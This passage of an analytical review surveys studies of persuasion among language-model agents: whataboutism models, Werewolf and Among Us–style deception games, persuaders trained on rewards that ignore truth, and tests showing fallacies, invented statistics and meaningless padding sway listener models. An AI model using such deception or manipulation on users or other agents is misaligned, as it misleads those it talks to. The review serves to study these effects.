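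Some replies of this kind are reasonable, however. In one of Bowell's examples, a manager asks Taylor to work over the weekend and excuses a colleague, Rowan, who has a hockey final. Taylor asks, "What about Rowan?" The question is whether Taylor should agree, and unfair treatment is relevant to that. But the objection would be much weaker if Rowan had given up a match to work an earlier weekend, so its strength depends on facts outside the exchange.

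The planner's reply about the March estimate works the same way. The reviewer's past mistake is irrelevant to whether the new estimate leaves out transfer fees. The agents can check that by looking at the supplier's price list.

Now suppose that the reviewer has offered its own estimate of $60,000 and nobody can check either figure. The group has to decide whose to trust, and past errors are relevant evidence. If the planner's estimates are typically off by $5,000 and the reviewer's by $15,000, independently and in either direction, a standard method is to weight each estimate by one over the square of its typical error. The planner's estimate then gets nine times the weight of the reviewer's, and the combined estimate is $42,000, compared with $50,000 for a simple average. But one mistake in March is weak evidence of a typical error, and the group would also need the planner's record.

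Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, formalise the appeal to a speaker's record, building on work by the philosopher Douglas Walton:

$$\text{Accept}(A) = \text{LogicalStatus}(A) \times \text{Ethos}(X)$$

Here $A$ is an argument, $X$ is the speaker, and $\text{Ethos}(X)$ is 1 if the speaker is credible and 0 if not. A successful attack on the critic sets the critic's value to 0, which removes the criticism without answering it. This may well describe how televised debates go, but it is too strong as a rule for judging estimates, because the agents would have to reject the reviewer's objection even if they had the price list. Multiplying by credibility makes more sense when a claim rests on the speaker's word.

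Casey and Aikin (2024) argue in *What About Whataboutism?* that comparing whataboutism to *tu quoque* captures only part of it. They see it as an argument about whether a discussion has covered all the relevant considerations, which need not accuse anyone of inconsistency. In their example, Tamir suggests buying a dishwasher, and Ronda asks about the price, the heat and the installation. These questions are fair, but she could go on to ask about the noise, the water, the electricity and the lost pleasure of drying dishes together, until the proposal looks weak only because there are so many objections. At that point, deflection turns into something like information overload. Agents may be especially prone to this, since a language model can write fifty such questions almost as easily as three.

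### A formal model of its social effects

Whataboutism may also affect how people behave before anyone criticises them. In *Whataboutism*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2026) model two rival camps whose members can say offensive things about the other side. Each member gets some satisfaction from giving offence, but incurs a penalty of 1 if the next speaker condemns it. The penalty always applies when the critic is from the member's own camp, but a member condemned by the rival camp can avoid it by citing an equally or more sensitive case in which someone from the critic's camp gave offence and nobody in that camp objected.

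A camp that stays silent about its own offenders starts a feedback loop. Its silence gives the other camp rebuttals, which reduce the consequences of offending. More members then offend and fewer condemn their own side, which creates still more rebuttals.

Let $g$ be the greatest satisfaction that anyone gets from giving offence, with members spread evenly between 0 and $g$. Let $q$ be the chance that a rival who speaks next condemns it. Without whataboutism, the share of members who hold back, and who condemn offenders in their own camp, is

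$$x_0 = \frac{q}{2g-1}$$

With whataboutism, the share in the model's one stable outcome is

$$x = x_0 \times \max(0,\ q - 2g + 2)$$

If $q$ is 0.6 and $g$ is 1.1, whataboutism reduces the share of members who hold back from 50 to 20 per cent. If $g$ rises to 1.35, about a quarter of members enjoy giving offence enough to do it even if condemnation is certain. Whataboutism then reduces the share who hold back from 35 per cent to zero, so the norm collapses. Eliaz and Spiegler also find that offence and whataboutism both become more common when polarisation makes people enjoy giving offence more and resent receiving it more.

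These results come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real people. One strong assumption is that a successful rebuttal removes the entire penalty from outside criticism. The mechanism also works only if members care about condemnation and can recall past cases. Two language-model agents that meet once to discuss a database have neither a reputation to protect nor a shared history. Agents that worked together for months and kept records of each other's mistakes would be closer to the model.

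### Evidence from language models

No published study appears to have counted whataboutism between language-model agents or tested its effect on a listener. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) come fairly close in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*. They counted fallacies in debates between agents running Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B. In most conditions, they found "fallacies of relevance" in almost half of the persuaders' statements. But they use that term for any argument whose premises don't adequately support its conclusion, a much broader category than deflection, and they report no separate figure for whataboutism.

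The closest direct evidence concerns how models answer attacks made by people. Gajewska and colleagues took 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character, and had five models write the reply. The human candidates had counterattacked in 32 per cent of cases. The models did so in 15 per cent when told simply to debate, and in 17 per cent when told to play the candidate. They more often disputed the charge or its relevance. Their rate of counterattack ranged from 2 or 3 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini to about a quarter for Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4.1.

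Some of these counterattacks were clearly whataboutism. For example, GPT-5.1, playing a candidate accused of embarrassing women, replied that the opponent's campaign had smeared women. Others may have been insults that didn't accuse the opponent of a similar fault, and the study doesn't separate the two. The researchers attribute the low rates to safety training, which is plausible, but they didn't compare models with and without it. No one measured whether the counterattacks persuaded a listener.

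A direct test could use the database dispute and change only the planner's reply. Some listeners would read the charge about the March estimate, while others would read an unrelated remark of the same length, a real answer to the objection, or a bare acknowledgement. The experimenters would also need to vary whether the objection is correct, whether the charge is true, and whether the listener has to judge the estimate or choose whose estimate to use. A listener that reasons well should ignore the charge when it can check the estimate, and give a true charge some weight when it can't.

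## What agents do unprompted in games and simulated communities

In many studies of agents' tactics, researchers give the agents roles and goals, let them talk without intervening, and label the messages afterwards. These studies can show which tactics agents use, how often, and in which roles, but not whether a tactic caused a win or a loss.

### The 640-game tournament

*Among Them* ran a tournament between eight models: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and the smallest and largest versions of Llama 3.1. In each game, one model played the impostor and another played all four crewmates. Every pair of models played 20 games, with each model as the impostor in ten. Each model also played ten games against itself, for a total of 640 games. The crewmates won if they finished ten tasks, voted out the impostor or lasted 40 rounds. The impostor won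 by killing crewmates until only one was left.

The crewmates won 388 games, or 61 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the best overall record, with 100 wins in 150 games, and GPT-4o had the worst, with 60. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Wins are a poor measure of persuasion because a player can win or lose without persuading anyone. For example, GPT-4o spent 76 per cent of its rounds as impostor pretending to do tasks, compared with 28 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its games as impostor often reached the round limit, which counts as a win for the crewmates.

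The tagger attached 23,571 labels to the discussions, about 37 per game. It found 22 of the 25 techniques in the catalogue, all except humour, sarcasm and self-deprecation. The most common were logical appeals and shifting the burden of proof. Shifting the burden of proof suits this game well because a player who saw nothing can still demand an alibi.

Crewmates appealed to logic and credibility much more often than impostors did. Impostors often used distraction, projection and deception, which crewmates rarely used. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, since only an impostor can project a killing they committed onto someone else. The result for distraction is more informative, because a crewmate under suspicion could also change the subject.

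### Why the players who persuaded more won less

Players that used more persuasive phrases tended to win less often, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.237, which means that about 6 per cent of the variation in winning was associated with the number of phrases. The correlation between the length of a player's output and winning was only −0.070, equivalent to half of one per cent of the variation. Output length probably includes private planning as well as speech, since Llama 3.1 8B produced about 85,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per game, far more than a few rounds of discussion would need.

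Neither correlation shows that persuasion backfires. Suppose that two extra persuasive phrases always raise a player's chance of winning by five percentage points. Players whom nobody suspects use two or four phrases and win 70 or 75 per cent of their games. Suspected players have more to answer, so they use eight or ten phrases, and they win 30 or 35 per cent. Using more phrases helps within each group, but across both groups it is negatively correlated with winning.

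The players' roles could produce a negative correlation between persuasive phrases and winning even if the phrases had no effect. Impostors won 39 per cent of games and crewmates 61 per cent, and an impostor questioned by four crewmates might also use more persuasive phrases than a typical crewmate.

In one game, an impostor called Dave accidentally posted some of its planning, beginning "As Dave the impostor", before giving an alibi about making coffee. When another player pointed this out, Dave replied that it was "just a meta-discussion" and not a confession, and the others voted Dave out. That reply adds to the count of persuasive phrases used by a losing player, but Dave wrote it because the game was already going badly. Impostors gave themselves away in 31 of the 640 games, and 23 of those impostors were Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Crewmates directly noticed only eight of the slips, so the outcome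 also depended on how carefully the other players read the messages.

A newer study, *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar association in Werewolf, a game in which secret "wolves" kill a player each night and everyone votes to remove a suspect each day. The researchers used a questionnaire to score models such as Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and GLM 4 on a scale from compliant to persuasive. The models then played in random roles, with a limit on message length. Models that scored nearer the persuasive end won 40 to 51 per cent of their games, compared with 54 to 57 per cent for those nearer the compliant end. The researchers suggest that assertive players attract scrutiny.

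That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each model played 72 games, and the best of the persuasive models won only two fewer than the worst of the compliant ones. In addition, the questionnaire measures a model's general tendency, not what it wrote during play. In further games with fixed roles, the same two model families seem to have played the wolves in two of the line-ups. They won 9 of 20 games in one line-up and 4 of 20 in the other, so the other players mattered too.

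### Separating the role from the lie

Impostors and crewmates differ not only in honesty but also in what they know, what they want and what they have to report. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 Chinese-language Werewolf games played by twelve models, including Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. A simple text classifier could distinguish the wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88 per cent accuracy, and villagers from players with special powers on the villagers' own side with 90 per cent accuracy. The classifier was therefore probably detecting what players had to talk about rather than whether they were lying. For example, a "seer" learns one player's side each night and often reports it.

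The researchers therefore compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, and adjusted for the model and the length of each statement. Wolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty, but each difference was tiny, roughly one extra match with the researchers' word list per 1,400 words. Wolves also used slightly more words associated with logical reasoning, whereas in *Among Them* the honest side appealed to logic more. The two studies used different games, models and measures, so neither result is a reliable guide to how deceptive agents argue in general.

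The wolves also used more words from the researchers' list of emotional language, but almost all of that difference came from one word, *tai*, meaning "too", as in "too much of a coincidence". Removing it from the list reduced the difference from 0.139 matches per 100 words to 0.002.

Three people also rated 392 of the statements without knowing the speakers' roles. The largest gap was in "overcompensation", or disproportionate defensive explanation, on which wolves scored 0.42 points higher than other players on a scale from 0 to 3. This fits the idea that players with something to hide explain themselves more. However, the researchers didn't check whether any statement was true, so the ratings can't show how models lie.

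Cui and colleagues also tested where these habits come from. They took 200 moments from the recorded games and had six models write the next speech, first as a villager and then as a wolf told to talk like one. The wolf speeches contained more expressions of certainty, although the preceding public discussion was identical. The prompt therefore changed the language, but it changed both the player's identity and its goal, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible.

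Much larger game studies of newer models measure success, not tactics. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran 31,472 games of Werewolf with models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They rated each model separately in each role, so that a model wouldn't look persuasive just because it had often drawn an easy role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash rated highest and did well on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did poorly as the seer. The researchers suggest that these two models struggled to share what they had learned without drawing suspicion, but this is a guess about the conversations, because the ratings come only from wins and losses. The team has released the full game records, so others could test this explanation by labeling the conversations.

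### How the setting changes the mix

*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) applied the same 25 labels to a simulated election on a platform modelled on Twitter. Two candidates and 16 voters posted, replied and voted over several simulated days. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Kimi K2. Across 11 elections, a tagging model attached 125,254 labels. Credibility appeals were the most common, at about 14 per cent of the total, followed by emotional and logical appeals. Vagueness and distraction were also in the top five.

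The order probably differs because of the task. Crewmates need to establish who was where, while voters have to decide whom to trust, and the election simulation also planted scandals about the leading candidate. Posts were limited to 280 characters, which helps explain why the tagger found no information overload in one of the two sets of elections.

The same model can also look very persuasive in one setting and not in another. In *Among Them*, the Claude models used 20 per cent more persuasive phrases than the other families. In the elections, Claude 3.5 Haiku received the fewest labels of any candidate model, though Bao points out that the label totals mostly reflect how often a model posted. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the most labels, but its results do not clearly show that more persuasion helps. It won all four of its elections in one set of runs, but won two, lost two and tied two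 in the other.

Logical appeals are also common when there is nothing to win. *Spontaneous Persuasion* had simulated users ask five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for information or advice. Without instructions to persuade, the models used logical appeals in 68.9 per cent of their turns. This rose to 77.4 per cent when the researchers told them to persuade. Among popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit, the figure was 22.6 per cent. Models may therefore use logical appeals in games as much because of how they usually write as because of any strategy. But their usual style varies with the subject, and in conversations about mental health the most common technique was encouragement.

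### Leaders sharing a limited resource

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation called AgentElect, in which a group of agents, usually eight, harvests from a common stock, such as the fish in a lake. What remains grows by a random factor between one and three, up to a maximum, and the simulation ends early if the stock nearly runs out. In the version with elections, candidates propose harvesting policies and the group votes. Each agent then decides privately how much to take, the leader reports on the harvest, and everyone discusses it.

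The researchers gave the leaders four kinds of persona. Altruistic leaders put the group's gain ahead of their own, and prosocial leaders also aim for a good result for the group. Individualistic leaders pursue their own gain, and competitive leaders also want to do better than everyone else. The prompts shaped the leaders' aims but didn't specify which appeals to use. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the appeals in what GPT-4o leaders wrote in groups with a single appointed leader. The table gives each appeal's share, first under a prompt that asked for honesty and then under one that allowed leaders to lie or leave things out.

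| Leader | Logical | Emotional | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.26 → 0.11 |
| Prosocial | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.24 |
| Individualistic | 0.76 → 0.79 | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.13 → 0.11 |
| Competitive | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.20 → 0.13 |

Under the honest prompt, the self-interested leaders relied more on logical appeals and less on emotional ones than the other leaders did. When the prompt allowed deception, the altruistic and prosocial leaders relied more on logic, so the four types became more alike. The competitive leaders' small rise in emotional appeals is within the margin of error. The shares of the three kinds of appeal add up to about 1, so a fall in one may only mean that a leader used more of another.

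The leaders also spoke in very different circumstances. Under the honest prompt, groups with a competitive leader lasted an average of 1.1 rounds out of a possible six, while groups with a prosocial leader lasted 5.8. The competitive leaders' figures therefore come mostly from a single discussion, usually as the stock was collapsing, and the prosocial leaders' figures cover nearly the whole simulation. Some of the difference in style may come from competitive leaders having to explain the collapse.

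Across all the models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 per cent more in total and survived 128.6 per cent longer than groups with no leader. The comparison is between ways of organising the group, so these gains support elected leadership and not any style of rhetoric. The prosocial leaders' restraint in harvesting is also a simpler explanation for their groups' success than their emotional appeals. With a full stock and average regrowth, each agent could safely take 6.25 units per round. Prosocial leaders took 4.9 on average, and competitive leaders took 34.7.

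### A speaker trained on the next player's reply

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, trained a model to be persuasive in hidden-role games without telling it which tactics to use. One model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, drafts a message, and a much smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrites it. During training, the drafting model also lists three replies that the speaker would like to hear from the next player and three that it would not. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, stands in for the next player and estimates how likely each reply is after a given rewrite $u$. The rewrite earns the reward

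$$R(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \log P(d_k \mid u) - \sum_{k=1}^{3} \log P(b_k \mid u)$$

where $d_k$ are the desired replies and $b_k$ the unwanted ones. If one rewrite makes each desired reply twice as likely as another rewrite does, and each unwanted reply half as likely, its reward is higher by $6 \log 2$, or about 4.2. The small model produces eight rewrites at a time, and training makes it more likely to write like the ones that score above the group's average. Nothing in the reward depends on whether a message is true.

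The researchers then added the trained rewriter to existing agents in 500 matches of each game. In Werewolf, a basic agent's win rate rose from 35.0 to 39.7 per cent. In Avalon, a game in which a hidden minority sabotages missions, the agent's win rate on the evil side rose from 16.0 to 30.9 per cent. Just asking a model to make the drafts more persuasive helped much less. In a separate test of 50 Werewolf matches per method, the village side won 18 per cent with no rewriting, 22 per cent with an untrained rewriter and 52 per cent with the trained one.

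Because the rest of the agent stayed the same, this is much better evidence than any count of labels that wording affects results. It doesn't show which tactic was responsible, since a rewrite can change the argument, tone and facts together. Messages also tended to get longer as training went on, and longer messages went with more wins, the reverse of the weak correlation in *Among Them*. But the study doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content.

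One of the researchers' examples comes from One Night Ultimate Werewolf, in which players may swap role cards during the night and then belong to the side of their new card. Player 4 had secretly taken the werewolf card from Player 5. In the draft, Player 4 accused Player 5 without giving a reason. In the rewrite, Player 4 worked through a different swap, between Players 3 and 5, and correctly concluded that Player 5 now held the seer's card. Player 4 then reasoned that the werewolf must be someone outside that swap and cast suspicion on Player 1, without ever mentioning the theft. From the discussion alone, this misdirection would look like an ordinary logical appeal.

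Player 5 replied that it was confused about its role and that Player 4's logic "seems off", so the message spread doubt without being fully convincing. The training also did not reliably help agents in that position. The basic agent's win rate on the werewolf side of this game was 39.6 per cent with the rewriter and 40.0 per cent without it. A stronger agent's win rate rose from 47.4 to 50.6 per cent with the rewriter.

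## Experiments with one persuader and one listener

Researchers can test whether logical appeals persuade a model more than emotional ones by assigning the persuader a tactic instead of letting it choose. In the simplest version, one persuader addresses one listener about one question, and the researchers count how often the listener changes its answer.

### Sound arguments and fallacies

In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind, called LOGICOM. They used two opposing claims on each of 100 controversial topics, such as whether declawing a cat should be legal. GPT-3.5 argued for every claim, and the listener was either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. After each round, a third model, usually PaLM, judged whether the listener now accepted the claim. Each debate lasted at most ten rounds.

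In one condition, the persuader simply argued its case. In another, a helper model rewrote each message to include a fallacy, such as a personal attack, a straw man, an appeal to emotion or false information. GPT-3.5 accepted 29 per cent of claims after ordinary arguments and 37 per cent after fallacious ones. GPT-4 accepted 37 and 67 per cent, respectively. The paper's summary gives the increases as 41 and 69 per cent, but the average acceptance rates above imply increases of about 28 and 81 per cent.

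A rewrite might improve a message even without a fallacy, so the researchers also tried a helper that had to keep the argument fair. GPT-4 accepted 28 per cent of the claims only when the persuader had the fallacious helper, and less than 1 per cent only when it had the fair one. For GPT-3.5, the gap was much smaller, at 17.7 against 10.5 per cent. Rewriting alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

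It is less clear that bad logic explains this. An invented statistic is a false premise, and a listener that cannot look it up may still reason correctly from it. The claims also had no agreed right answers, so accepting one wasn't necessarily a mistake. The acceptance rates include debates in which the listener agreed from the start. When the listener initially disagreed, GPT-3.5 changed its position in 16 per cent of debates and GPT-4 in 20 per cent, across all conditions.

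Both models are now very old. Later researchers also improved the method by asking listeners directly for their views, using questions with known answers, and testing whether listeners accept good corrections as well as bad ones.

### Following a listener's opinion

Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, track the listener's opinion through a whole conversation:

1. The listener reads a claim, gives its view, and rates its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support).
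2. The persuader argues for the claim, whatever its own opinion.
3. The listener replies and gives a new rating. The persuader then tries again, with up to four arguments in the long version of the test and only one in the short version.
4. If the listener reports a 5, the arguments stop early.
5. The experimenters ask the listener for its final opinion and rating.

For each claim, a listener's opening message and rating are the same for every persuader, so no persuader gets an easier start.

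The score is the change in the listener's rating as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. If $s_0$ is the first rating and $s_T$ the last, the score is

$$\frac{s_T - s_0}{5 - s_0} \text{ for a rise, and } \frac{s_T - s_0}{s_0 - 1} \text{ for a fall.}$$

A listener that moves from 2 to 4 scores 0.67 because it has covered two of the three available steps. One that moves from 2 to 1 scores −1, so the score penalises arguments that backfire. The formula gives odd results near the ends of the scale. A move from 4 to 5 scores 1, but a move from 1 to 4 scores only 0.75, even though the second listener has changed sides.

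The researchers used 961 debatable claims and 817 false answers to factual questions. In the long version, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and roughly 30 per cent more effective than Claude 3 Haiku. The ranking of persuaders was much the same for both kinds of claim, but the ranking of listeners changed. GPT-4o resisted false factual claims over 50 per cent better than Llama 3.3 70B did, yet on debatable claims its position shifted more than that of the smaller GPT-4o mini. For most persuaders, the first two arguments had the largest effect.

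On false claims, the listeners' average agreement fell at the separate final question, whichever model was persuading. The researchers attribute the fall to conversations in which a strong listener had changed a weaker persuader's mind. The listener then reported that it agreed with the persuader, which was no longer defending the claim. Its rating dropped when the final question reminded it what the claim was. An experiment that recorded only the ratings given during the conversation would have counted these cases as successful persuasion.

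The listeners' ratings of their own stances look reasonably trustworthy. Human annotators read 125 conversations and put the listener on the same side (for, against or neutral) as its own rating 76 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception. When the researchers asked it repeatedly about the same claims, its opening rating matched its most common answer only 16 per cent of the time, so many of its apparent changes in stance may be noise.

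Most persuaders also did better when they agreed with the claim. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports the same pattern in debates on subjective questions. This makes experiments that assign a tactic harder to interpret, because a model told to use logical arguments may make weaker ones for a claim it rejects.

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a listener's resistance as one minus the persuader's success rate. The resistance score therefore describes a pair of models and cannot be attributed to either one alone. The table shows why this matters, using results for newer models from *Inter-Agent Influence*. It lists estimates of the effect of persuasion in one of the study's environments. An estimate of zero means that persuasion made no difference.

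| Persuader | Gemma 4 31B listening | GPT-5.4 mini listening | Claude Sonnet 4.6 listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Opus 4.6 had more effect on Gemma than on GPT-5.4 mini, while GPT-5.4 had more effect on GPT-5.4 mini than on Gemma, so no single ranking of how persuadable the listeners are fits both persuaders. The differences between persuader-listener pairs are also far larger than most of the measured differences between tactics.

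### Logic against emotion

The persuaders in both of these experiments chose their own arguments, so neither experiment compares logical with emotional appeals. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison in a test called DuET-PD. Its 1,122 multiple-choice questions are either exam questions in subjects such as law and chemistry or safety questions with one safe answer. The listeners were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families.

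The listener first answers the question. If its answer is right, it then receives three messages supporting a plausible wrong answer, and if not, three messages supporting the right one. After each message, the experimenters ask the question again without adding this check to the conversation history.

Every message starts by asserting that a particular option is correct. In the "repetition" condition, the message ends there. In the other six conditions, it continues with a logical argument, a piece of evidence, an expert's endorsement, an institution's endorsement, or an appeal to positive or negative emotion. Comparing these conditions with repetition therefore measures what the argument adds to a bare assertion. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the arguments in advance, so they don't depend on what the listener says.

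The two flip rates have different denominators. The corrective flip rate is the share of initially wrong answers that are right after three messages. The misleading flip rate is the share of initially right answers that are wrong after three messages, even if the listener's new answer is not the one the persuader argued for.

GPT-4o began with 55.85 per cent of the exam questions right, and misleading messages flipped 51.08 per cent of those answers, so the model kept almost half of its correct answers. The paper describes GPT-4o as keeping its correct answer in only 27.32 per cent of cases, but that figure is the share of all the questions that it still had right, 0.5585 × (1 − 0.5108).

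The next table gives both flip rates in per cent, averaged over the exam and safety questions, and the gap between them in percentage points.

| Tactic | Closed models: corrective | Closed models: misleading | Gap | Open models: corrective | Open models: misleading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition only | 78.08 | 32.21 | 45.87 | 84.37 | 76.02 | 8.35 |
| Logical appeal | 85.43 | 40.29 | 45.14 | 83.72 | 73.41 | 10.31 |
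| Evidence | 85.78 | 40.93 | 44.85 | 82.69 | 73.98 | 8.71 |
| Institution's endorsement | 84.24 | 40.21 | 44.03 | 83.44 | 76.00 | 7.44 |
| Expert's endorsement | 81.99 | 38.29 | 43.70 | 83.47 | 74.57 | 8.90 |
| Positive emotion | 79.62 | 34.14 | 45.48 | 79.53 | 65.79 | 13.74 |
| Negative emotion | 80.92 | 34.71 | 46.21 | 81.21 | 65.85 | 15.36 |

Logical appeals changed the models' answers more often than emotional ones. In the two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the difference was about 5 or 6 percentage points in both directions. But most of the effect came from repetition alone. Repeating the answer without an argument corrected 78 per cent of the closed models' mistakes, and adding a logical argument raised that to 85 per cent. In the open models, no kind of argument did better than repeating the answer.

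Better arguments also didn't help the closed models tell good advice from bad, since the gap stayed between 43.7 and 46.2 points for every tactic. If a persuader tries to correct 100 of a closed model's wrong answers and overturn 100 of its right ones, adding a logical argument to the assertion produces about seven more corrections and eight more errors.

Emotional appeals widened the gap in the open models because they weakened misleading messages more than corrective ones. In the same example, adding negative emotion would prevent ten errors and lose about three corrections, so the listener would end up with about seven more right answers.

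The gap was already 46 points in the closed models under repetition, when there was no argument to judge. Most of it must therefore come from the models' prior knowledge or from differences between the questions, so it does not show that the listeners recognised good arguments. A model probably abandons its correct answers less often because the questions it gets right tend to be easier for it.

True answers normally have better support, so evidence should have widened the gap if listeners could judge it well. However, GPT-4o mini wrote equally polished support for both sides. For one psychology question, messages for both the right and wrong answers cite the American Psychological Association. The expert endorsements quote a "Dr. Jane Smith" for one answer and a "Dr. John Smith" for the other. A listener that cannot look these people up can only rely on its existing knowledge of psychology.

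The emotional appeals also suited exam questions poorly. In the same psychology example, the appeal to negative emotion warns of chaos and a damaged reputation if the listener picks the wrong term. This has no bearing on which term is right, and it resembles the stock appeals that Aristotle objected to. The result may not apply to an emotional appeal that raises a relevant consideration, such as harm to patients.

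The averages obscure large differences between the two kinds of question. On exam questions, all nine models accepted corrections more readily than errors. On safety questions, five of the seven open models were easier to move towards an unsafe answer than towards the safe one. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 94 per cent of its safe answers but corrected only 72 per cent of its unsafe ones. GPT-4o resisted persuasion in both directions, abandoning 12 per cent of its safe answers and correcting 26 per cent of its unsafe ones.

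### How models' judgements differ from people's

People may respond to emotional appeals more than models do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared the two using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and give a "delta" to any reply that changes it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.5, played the author of the post and judged whether each reply would change their view.

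The models were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be wrong about 50 per cent of the time, because half the replies had succeeded. The models' chance-corrected agreement with the real authors ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed with one another much more than with people.

Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42 per cent of the human authors, but the models accepted only 24 per cent of these replies on average. Replies that also appealed to credibility persuaded more models than people. Those that combined credibility with emotion persuaded 43 per cent of people and 49 per cent of models, and those that used all three appeals persuaded 57 per cent of people and 66 per cent of models.

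The result for emotion fits DuET-PD's, but most emotional replies also contained a logical argument. Only about 1 per cent of the replies, or roughly 60, used emotion alone, so the human figure could easily be ten points too high or too low. The 24 per cent is an average over eight models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 discounts emotion as much as the older ones.

The comparison is more reliable for features that occur throughout the data. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. Replies that used words that weren't in the original post did better with people but worse with models. An agent that tests its arguments on another model may therefore learn to repeat its audience's words when a human reader would want a new idea.

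All eight models also became harder to persuade when they were asked to predict the author's reaction instead of playing the author. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, wrongly expected success in 9 per cent of cases, down from 38 per cent, and wrongly expected failure in 38 per cent, up from 8 per cent. Some of what looks like persuasion in a conversation may therefore be a tendency to accommodate the speaker.

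### Explicit reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, often called "thinking", before they reply. In *Disagreements in Reasoning*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether this makes a model more persuasive and harder to persuade. They tested seven models, including o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, some of which can run with thinking on or off. The persuader argued for a wrong option on exam questions that the listener had answered correctly.

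Switching on thinking reduced the share of listeners that adopted the wrong answer by about 8 percentage points on average when the persuader sent only its finished message. The reduction was about 30 points when the persuader also sent its own thinking.

Showing a persuader's thinking to the listener raised the persuader's success by an average of 21 points. Turning on thinking without showing it did not reliably make the finished message more effective. To find out why showing the thinking helped, the researchers replaced it with other text.

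| What the persuader attached to its message | Listeners persuaded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.31% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.34% |
| Its own thinking | 65.78% |
| Mismatched thinking from another model | 32.42% |

Meaningless padding produced a gain of 16 points, more than four fifths of the 19.5 points gained from real thinking. This suggests that coherent reasoning does not drive the effect, contrary to the researchers' conclusion. The content does seem to matter when it conflicts with the message, since mismatched thinking made persuasion less effective than attaching nothing.

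The padding condition comes closest of these experiments to information overload, although the padding contained no information. It may have made the question harder for the listener to keep track of, or the listener may treat a long message as a sign of effort. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In a separate test, longer arguments were also usually more persuasive, though the gains shrank as length increased.

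The answer format probably exaggerated the listeners' weakness. Listeners had to reply with a single letter and no explanation, so models without a thinking mode couldn't work through the argument first. Prompting them to think step by step helped slightly, and a prompt to look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims also reduced persuasion. But every objective question in this study paired a right answer with a wrong argument. A listener that rejected every argument would have had a perfect score, so the results don't show whether thinking also makes models reject valid corrections.

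### Training persuaders

Researchers can also reward a model for changing listeners' minds and see which tactics it adopts. In *ToMAP*, the persuader is a small model with 3 billion parameters. Before each turn, it lists three objections the listener might have to its claim. A separate classifier then predicts from the conversation how strongly the listener holds each objection. The persuader receives these predictions as input when it writes its next argument.

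Training rewards each argument based on the share of the remaining distance it moves the listener's agreement score. Other rewards control format and discourage repetition. The persuasion reward does not depend on whether an argument is true.

The table shows how far, in percentage points, a persuader built on Qwen2.5-3B moved each of three listeners, averaged over three sets of topics. During training, the persuader practised only on Qwen2.5-7B.

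| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B listening | Llama 3.1 8B listening | Phi-4 listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Trained without predictions | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Trained with predictions | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |

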